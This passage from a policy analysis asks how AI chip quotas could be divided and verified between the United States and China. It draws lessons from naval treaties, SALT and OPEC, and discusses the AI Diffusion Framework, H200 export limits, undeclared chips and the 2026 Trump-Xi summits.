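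In 1974, US and Soviet negotiators tentatively agreed that each side could put MIRVs on no more than 1,320 missiles and other delivery vehicles. The SALT II treaty of 1979 (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) set a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250, but the US Senate never ratified it. Negotiators did not begin to reverse the growth in warheads until the START I treaty of 1991. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) estimates that Soviet strategic warheads were by then already below their 1989 peak of 11,540. The collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to say how much of the later decline the treaty caused.

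### OPEC's quotas and the jump in reserves

Oil quotas, like chip quotas but unlike arms limits, restrict a good that earns money every day. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has tried since 1982 to control the price of crude by agreeing on production quotas, according to The Washington Institute. Each member gains if it pumps more while the others restrict their output.

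OPEC's members never settled on a formula for dividing the total. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge* discusses candidates including past production, population, production costs, dependence on oil revenue and foreign debt, each of which had a drawback. For example, basing quotas on past production encourages members to pump more when demand is high, and compensating for debt rewards financial mismanagement. The members agreed only that a country's production capacity put a practical upper limit on its quota.

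In the 1980s, OPEC members' quotas depended partly on the oil reserves they reported. Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* lists the changes in those reported figures.

| Country | Year | Increase in reported reserves, billions of barrels |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 26 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1986 | 64 |
| Iran | 1986 | 34 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 28 |
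| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 85 |
| Total | | 237 |

Other compilations give different years, and some give a larger increase for Iraq, but all show sudden jumps. The Christian Science Monitor's *Does OPEC really have 80 percent of the world's oil* puts the increases at roughly 40% to 200% in a single year.

Several writers blame the quotas for the surge in reported reserves. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991* points out that the surge came without significant new discoveries and while prices were falling, when companies usually have less reason to look for oil. Tippee (2010), in *OPEC's reserves reflect politics*, argues that linking quotas to reserves encourages members to exaggerate them, and saw signs that they were doing so again in 2010. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's evolving role* notes a gap of 250 billion barrels between OPEC's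 reported reserves and an estimate by the geologist C. J. Campbell. That is close to the total of the 1980s increases, though Campbell may have discounted those same increases.

The opposing explanation is that the old figures were too low. Western companies had run many of the fields before governments took them over, and defenders of the new numbers say the companies had estimated cautiously. On this view, the national oil companies were making overdue corrections. The Saudi case also fits the quota explanation poorly. MERIP's *OPEC Since the Gulf War* (1992) reports that Saudi Arabia insisted on a guaranteed share of about 25% of OPEC's total after the price collapse of 1986. It reported the largest reserve increase of all two years later, when its share should already have been secure, although it may have wanted to protect that share against its neighbours' new claims.

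Outsiders cannot settle the question without data for each field, which the governments keep secret. The timing makes it likely that quotas influenced when members revised their figures, and perhaps by how much, but it does not show that the reported oil did not exist.

OPEC's quotas restrained production only at times. In 1986 Saudi Arabia used its spare capacity and large financial reserves to impose discipline. The average price for the year fell to about $14 a barrel, and members then accepted new quotas with a target of $18. *An Estimation of the Drivers Behind OPEC's Quota Decisions* (2018), a statistical study from the Saudi research centre KAPSARC, found that quotas significantly affect the output of the Gulf states and Iran, which also respond to whether other members comply. Tippee notes that quotas hardly mattered between 2002 and 2008, because the market needed nearly all the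 oil that members could pump. Members kept competing for market share throughout, partly by bargaining over the baseline, and competed through production again whenever discipline weakened.

### What carries over to chips

Like the 1922 rule for cruisers, a training compute cap limits the size of each item but not the total. Navies responded by building many cruisers at or near the maximum size, and developers would probably do the same with training runs, putting the spare effort into experiments and longer reasoning. A chip quota is closer to the limit on total battleship tonnage. Its weakness is that better methods can get more out of each chip, just as fitting more warheads to each missile got around limits on the number of missiles.

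Negotiators may leave such a gap open on purpose. Kissinger welcomed a contest in technology because he expected to win it, and an American government confident in its laboratories' methods could likewise prefer a limit on compute that leaves research unrestricted. The Soviet Union took about four years to follow the United States into MIRVs. By most estimates Chinese AI developers are only months behind, so the American advantage would last for a much shorter time.

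Any quota based on existing holdings gives states a reason to enlarge the baseline. SALT I allowed each side the submarines that were "operational and under construction" on the day of signing (*1972 SALT I*, 1972), which favoured whichever side had more in its shipyards. A chip agreement that counted orders or unfinished data centres would similarly reward a rush to place orders. If quotas relied on reported holdings, states could also gain by misreporting them. A state that had to cut its declared stock by half would gain by declaring chips it did not have, as OPEC members may have done with oil, while a state under a fixed ceiling would gain by hiding chips. Listing individual items, as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty did with ships, makes exaggeration harder, but for chips it would require checking millions of serial numbers.

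People also read ratios as a sign of rank, whatever their military effect. Many Japanese officers objected to 60% partly because of the rank it implied. Americans reacted similarly to the higher Soviet ceilings in SALT I, even though the United States had more warheads. Marshall Wright, an official who dealt with Congress, predicted that only the most sophisticated 5% of Americans would accept the administration's explanation. A chip quota that gave China a fixed fraction of the American total would invite a similar objection in Beijing, and so would an equal quota in Washington.

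### Where the comparison breaks down

These arms agreements limited things that outsiders could count. A battleship takes years to build in a yard that foreign attachés can watch, and the SALT I negotiators relied on satellites instead of inspectors, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Each side promised not to interfere with the other's checks. Observers still had trouble with anything they could not see. Other governments could not easily tell from a distance that some Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over 10,000 tons. American intelligence agencies were unsure how many warheads each Soviet missile carried, so Norris and colleagues often had to assume the maximum.

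With chips, much more is hidden, because satellites cannot show what runs inside a data centre. An agreement that copied SALT I's methods could therefore do little more than locate the largest sites.

The biggest difference between missile limits and compute caps is the pace of improvement. The number of warheads per American missile launcher rose fourfold between 1969 and 1977. Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would cut the compute needed to train a given model to a quarter in a little over seven months. That fourfold saving matters less than a fourfold increase in warheads, since it is worth about five months of recent frontier progress, but another one would follow much sooner.

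The 1922 naval treaty assumed that a battleship would last 20 years and scheduled a review of new technology after eight. If training efficiency tripled each year, the slowest of the main estimates, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability would fall about 6,500-fold in eight years. Negotiators took eight years to extend the naval limits to cruisers. After SALT I, they took 19 years to begin reversing the growth in warheads. A chip agreement that needed a new treaty for each substitute would be out of date before its second conference.

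The naval arms treaties saved governments money. Battleships earned no revenue, so the United States, Britain and Japan could cut their budgets by scrapping them. AI chips earn revenue and serve hospitals, banks and factories as well as frontier laboratories, so a state hurts its own economy with every chip it gives up. Oil quotas are a closer comparison in that respect, and OPEC's members cheated on them even though the quotas were meant to make all of them richer. OPEC also had a way to punish cheating that rivals in AI lack. Saudi Arabia could flood the market to make overproduction unprofitable, and it could bear the lost revenue. A state that responded to a rival's hidden chips by expanding its own AI development would restart the race that the quota was supposed to slow.

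## How chip quotas could be divided among rivals

The United States has twice written numerical limits on the AI chips other countries may buy. It set both unilaterally, so neither shows what two rivals would accept. But negotiators of a mutual quota would have to choose a unit, decide whose chips to count and settle the exemptions, as American officials did.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of worldwide export rules for advanced chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the goal as keeping the world's AI on "American rails".

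Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that the framework sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips largely without licences. China, Russia and about 20 other states under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused licences. Each of the roughly 150 remaining countries received a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 50,000 top-end chips.

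TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations, so its TPP is the same. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity that changed the estimated training times in MIRI's draft agreement by a factor of two.

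The quotas were to run for three years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says that officials would count exports from 1 January 2025, twelve days before they announced the rules. They would normally approve licences until a country had used up its quota, and would refuse them after that. A country could double its quota by giving certain assurances to the American government.

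Much of the trade would have escaped the quotas. A buyer could import about 1,700 top-end chips a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the quota, so 30 buyers could have imported a country's three-year quota in one year. Large cloud companies from allied countries could apply for a separate status with no ceiling on their total purchases. They had to keep at least 75% of their computing power in allied countries and could put no more than 7% in any one quota country. A company with two million H100-equivalents could still have placed 140,000 in a single country, almost three times that country's own quota, so the national limits restricted who owned the chips more than where they were located.

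Nvidia denounced the rules, and the European Commission objected because most EU members were in the quota group. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them, complaining among other things that they reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. It formally rescinded the framework only in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Since officials never enforced a quota, the framework is no evidence of how well quotas work. The complaint about status is still relevant, because a rival would probably mind second-tier status more than friendly countries did.

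### A volume limit on the H200

The other limit applies to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The memory condition is needed because TPP doesn't account for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its faster memory makes it better at running models.

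For each product, total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or divert factory capacity from them, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples. The rule came alongside a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips (Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so those bound for China would have to enter the United States for testing and might incur the duty.

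Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said that controlled sales would strengthen American technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The limit is a 2:1 ratio applied to each product separately, so if American customers received two million H200s, China could buy up to one million. If American customers moved on to newer chips that China may not buy, China's ceiling would stop rising and the overall ratio would widen in America's favour. The ceiling adjusts without new negotiations because it depends on the leader's own purchases, but a follower would be unlikely to agree to it for the same reason.

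The limit has had little chance to bind, because a ceiling on imports has no effect on a state that does not want to import. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that when the rule came out, David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, said China was rejecting the H200.

### Four ways to divide the chips

Two rivals could freeze their present shares, accept equal ceilings, negotiate a ratio in between, or limit only imports. The table compares these rules using the sixteenfold American advantage in compute and the 3.25 months of lead per doubling that IFP's estimate implies. The holdings of 16 million and 1 million H100-equivalents are round numbers chosen for illustration.

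| Rule | American to Chinese chips | Lead from compute | What would have to change, starting from 16 million and 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze present shares | 16:1 | 13 months | Nothing |
| Negotiated ratio | 4:1 | 6.5 months | United States cuts to 4 million, or China grows to 4 million |
| Negotiated ratio | 5:3 | 2.4 months | United States cuts to 1.7 million, or China grows to 9.6 million |
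| Equal ceilings | 1:1 | None | United States cuts to 1 million, or China grows to 16 million |
| Limit imports only | Depends on each state's factories | 18 to 22 months if chips matched present production | China loses access to foreign chips |

Freezing chip stocks at current levels is the easiest rule to describe and would not require any state to give up chips, but it would make China's disadvantage permanent. Equal ceilings would satisfy Beijing's demand for equality, but the United States could then stay ahead only through its better methods.

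Intermediate ratios are worth less to the leader than they appear. The 5:3 ratio that the United States and Japan accepted for battleships would, if applied to chips, preserve less than a fifth of the lead that compute now provides, because the lead depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Even a 4:1 ratio would halve the lead, and copying could cancel the rest, though China would still own only a quarter as many chips as the United States. An unequal quota could therefore offend China without preserving the US lead.

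How the rivals reach a ratio matters as much as the ratio itself. If the United States cut its stock to get from 16:1 to 5:3, it would lose about 90% of its chips, worth 10.6 months of progress at the same rate, and the frontier would slow. If China were instead allowed to grow into that ratio, the American frontier would stop gaining from new chips, but China could keep expanding for years because its ceiling would be far above its current stock.

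Import limits would be the easiest to check, because most of the information is in the sellers' records. They would not restrict the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and the ratio of American to Chinese chips would depend on how many each country's factories made. The American lead would widen at the present gap in production, which Fist and colleagues put at 50 to 100 times. It would shrink again if Chinese factories caught up, and a ban on imports gives them more reason to try to do so.

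The United States and China might agree more easily to a ratio that changed on a schedule. If the permitted ratio of American to Chinese chips started at 16 to 1 and halved every year, the two sides would reach parity after four years. Beijing could accept a temporary second place more easily than a permanent one. But Washington would have more reason to leave the agreement each year, so Beijing might doubt that it would ever receive the last and most valuable steps toward parity.

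#### Laboratories and nations

The sixteenfold figure compares leading American laboratories with leading Chinese ones, but a quota would apply to states. Estimates of the national ratio are closer to nine or ten to one. A freeze at 10:1 would preserve a lead of 10.8 months, but only if both countries used the same share of their chips for frontier AI.

A national quota does not fix the ratio of computing power between the two countries' frontier developers. Suppose the United States had ten times as many chips as China, American frontier developers used a fifth of their country's chips, and the Chinese government directed two fifths of China's to its own developers. The ratio between the developers would then be 5:1, and the American lead from compute would be 7.5 months. The Chinese government could make that change without acquiring any more chips or breaking the agreement. The American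 government could respond in the same way, but this would leave less computing power for other users.

### What the text would have to define

#### The unit

The American rules show that a single measure of speed is not enough. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is much further behind Nvidia's Rubin R200 in speed than in memory. If a quota counted only operations, China could hold 25 Ascends for every Rubin. Together, those 25 chips would have five times the Rubin's memory speed and more than 12 times its memory. They would use more electricity and be harder to connect, but would be well suited to running models for users. Washington would therefore want memory to count. Beijing could reply that its chips should count for less because they are harder to use together.

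#### The baseline

The Diffusion Framework counted only new exports, so it did not have to establish how many chips each country already owned. A seller that writes its own rules can do this. In an agreement between rivals, each state's opening declaration of its chips matters most, because any chip left out can stay uncounted for as long as the agreement lasts.

Sellers' records would help an inspector check the American-designed chips that China declares, but those records list smuggled chips as sales to other buyers. A state might also exaggerate its stock, as OPEC members may have done with their oil reserves. Setting the cut-off date in the past would reduce the incentive to buy chips in a hurry. Washington's twelve-day backdating did this on a small scale, but months of public negotiation would give buyers much more warning.

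#### Chips abroad

A chip in Malaysia that an American company owns and rents to a Chinese developer could plausibly count towards any of three countries' quotas. The American rule of November 2026 counts chips by where the customer is based. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another restricted country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. The rule can also cover chips already in place if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers.

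Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 50% utilisation, that many chips could match the estimated training compute of DeepSeek's R1 in about four months. The limit would therefore block a frontier training run but still allow useful smaller ones, and a company could exceed it by renting chips from several unconnected data centres.

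Counting chips by customer would stop a state from evading its quota by renting chips abroad. However, each state's total would change with every rental contract, and inspectors would need to see customer lists. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that under the American rule, if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the authorities presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. An agreement between equals would need a similar presumption, and each government would have to accept it against its own companies. Counting by location would be simpler, but any rival with enough money could then exceed its quota by renting chips in neutral countries.

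#### Military and domestic chips

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to let inspectors into its military data centres. Each could instead have a fixed allowance of chips that nobody inspects. An allowance of 100,000 chips each would add 10% to a Chinese quota of one million and less than 1% to an American quota of 16 million, so Washington would probably want allowances in proportion to the quotas. The alternative is to count military chips when they leave the factory and deduct them from the quota without asking where they go.

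Counting chips at the factory would require observers at every plant, including those of Huawei's suppliers, and would not cover military chips made before the agreement. But it would let both states include their armed forces in the total without revealing what the chips are computing.

#### Retirement

A chip still works after a state removes it from its declared list. If the state may replace it with a new one, an undeclared stock of old chips would slowly build up unless the quota required proof of destruction. Scrapping a battleship was easy to observe, but an inspector would have to match each destroyed chip to its serial number, using a register that recorded chips from manufacture onward.

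#### Revision

American officials declined to fix national allocations beyond the first period, saying that security needs, geopolitics and the industry were all changing. A government that sets quotas for others can keep the freedom to change them, but a rival would not sign an agreement that let the other side revise the rival's quota alone. Requiring both to consent would create the same veto as in MIRI's draft. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observe that AI is moving too fast for most institutions, including governments, to keep up. An automatic formula would need less diplomacy, but it would have to follow a quantity that both sides measured in the same way, such as chip speed. Estimates of training efficiency differ too widely for it to be used.

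### Undeclared chips and small quotas

Verification will miss some chips, and how much they matter depends on the size of the quota. The next table shows what 100,000 undeclared H100-equivalents would add to quotas of different sizes, again at 3.25 months per doubling.

| Declared quota | Undeclared chips as a share of the quota | Extra lead for the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 1 to 2 days |
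| 1 million | 10% | 2 weeks |
| 100,000 | 100% | 3.25 months |
| 10,000 | 1,000% | 11 months |

The calculation assumes that hidden chips are as useful as declared ones. In practice, a cheating state would have to scatter them, power them without attracting attention, and employ people who would keep the secret. Even so, 100,000 hidden chips is a realistic figure, since the middle estimate of the chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone was 140,000.

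Under a large quota, neither government has much to gain from hiding a small share of its chips, and an inspection system that missed 1% of chips might be good enough. The same system would be useless under a quota of 100,000, so governments that wanted deeper cuts would need to know much more about each other before making them. A given number of hidden chips also matters more on the side with the smaller quota. If the quotas were 16 million chips for the United States and one million for China, 100,000 hidden chips would advance China by about two weeks and the United States by about a day, so Washington would press for stricter inspections than Beijing would need to feel secure.

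As training methods improve, governments have to shrink chip quotas to keep the best trainable model at a constant level, and smaller quotas make undeclared chips matter more. If training efficiency rises tenfold a year, two governments would have to cut a quota of ten million chips to 100,000 within two years. A state hiding 100,000 chips would add only 1% to its computing power at the start, but would double it after the cut. If efficiency rose threefold a year, the same problem would arise in the fifth year.

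### Chips in exchange for safeguards

A state might accept limits in return for access to chips it could not otherwise buy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would certify whether each state properly regulated its frontier developers, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The scheme would begin with unique identifiers and a register of chips, then add random audits and records of every change of owner, and later add security features inside the chips.

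Belfield argues that the AI chip supply chain suits this kind of control better than the nuclear supply chain. Between six and 59 companies make each of the goods that nuclear suppliers restrict, whereas one to three companies control many steps in making AI chips. Belfield adds that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for large numbers of chips.

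A certificate is a condition of entry, so on its own it would not determine how many chips each state could have. It could be combined with a quota, as in the Diffusion Framework, which offered to double the allocation of countries that gave assurances. This exchange is attractive to states with no other supplier. China would be harder to persuade because, although it wants advanced chips, it has already turned down the H200, and the offer becomes less attractive with each year of Chinese production. Belfield's most ambitious scheme, an American-led joint project with allies, leaves agreements with adversaries until its last phase.

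### What Washington and Beijing have asked for

Simon Goldstein and Salib think Beijing will refuse permanent second place, which rules out a simple freeze. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten trade with China, a tactic they call "throttling", to bring it into a mutual deal. The threat would make refusing worse for China but would not change what the deal offers, so it would probably work better alongside a quota ratio that could become more favorable to China over time.

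The recent record of trade pressure is discouraging. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* recounts how China retaliated so effectively against the American tariffs of 2025 that Trump backed down. China could also withhold gallium, germanium and antimony, which American industry needs. It had suspended a ban on exporting them to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. A threat to restrict trade would be credible only if Washington could tolerate the response, though a government that saw the AI race as a matter of survival might accept economic harm that it would not accept over tariffs.

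Before Trump and Xi Jinping's September 2026 summit in Washington, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed to set up the channel and that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The reported results included no limit on chips or training compute.

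In November the gap between the two positions became clearer. Washington issued its rule on overseas data centres three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. The rule followed a scandal over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, which led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

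At the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to guard against the risks of AI together and keep it under human control. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, announced the agreement and said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

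Each government is therefore asking for limits that mainly affect the other. Washington wants to limit China's chips without accepting a limit on its own. Beijing wants the chip controls removed and talks about safety in general terms that would not require it to declare anything. A quota would depend on the United States accepting a ceiling and China opening its data centres to inspectors, but neither has publicly offered this exchange. Each may be willing to consider more than it says in public, as the American codebreakers discovered Japan was in 1921.

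Chips are also tied to the rest of the US-China relationship. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the earlier summits produced a framework for reducing tariffs and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027. Washington could therefore offer lower tariffs in return for inspections, but a quarrel about minerals or soya beans could also upset a chip quota. GZERO Media expects Congress to add further export controls to a defence bill, and a president who promised Beijing more chips would need Congress not to block them.

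### Countries outside the bargain

A quota between two states does not control where other countries' chips go. If each of the roughly 150 countries in the Diffusion Framework's middle tier had used its full quota, they would have imported 7.5 million top-end chips in total. Twenty of them would have had a million, as many as China has in the illustrative table. Either rival could rent that capacity, and a third state with enough money could try to overtake both.

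In November 2026 the United States responded by controlling the intermediaries. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, although companies based in the United States are exempt if they report every month. The Commerce Department can also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the American measures, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

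Such pressure works while most advanced chips contain American technology. It is harder to sustain as an international rule because, as GZERO Media points out, many countries prefer to hedge between the two powers, often siding with one on defence and the other on trade. Under a joint quota, these countries would not have to choose sides, since both suppliers would ask for the same records. But countries that had no part in dividing the quotas would have little reason to accept small ones, and the European reaction to the Diffusion Framework suggests that allies would object as well.

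Finke considers how a third country could undermine an agreement between NATO members and China to cap training compute. In the example, a state outside the agreement that had been far behind acquires enough chips to train at the legal limit and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, which would give them time to stay ahead of the newcomer. If no such state existed, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

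Concern about third countries has ended a bargain between two rivals before. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had signed with the Soviet Union, saying it needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

### How a quota would end

Finke recommends a fixed five-year term for the agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Deferring the conditions would let members start without knowing what would make AI safe enough. They would keep control over the decision, since the organisation could only propose conditions.

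Finke warns that under a fixed term, companies confident that the limits would expire would spend the last years preparing to expand rapidly. If members instead agreed to relax the limits after a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep them could cause an accident. Such a period would also be weak evidence of what would happen without the limits.

Finke's proposal assumes a cap on training compute, which a government can lift in a day. Lifting a chip quota takes effect more slowly, because each state has to make or buy the additional chips, and the state with more factories can add them faster. Suppose the United States and China had equal quotas of one million chips, and when the agreement expired the United States could make five million a year and China 100,000. After a year the United States would have 6 million chips and China 1.1 million, and the American lead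 from compute would have grown from zero to about eight months.

Equal ceilings would therefore be worth less to China than they seem, unless it used the agreement period to build its own chip factories. If it did, the United States would have a reason to demand limits on production too, and observers in Chinese chip plants to check them. The longer the agreement lasted, the further the balance of chipmaking capacity could shift from the one on which the two sides had based their quotas.
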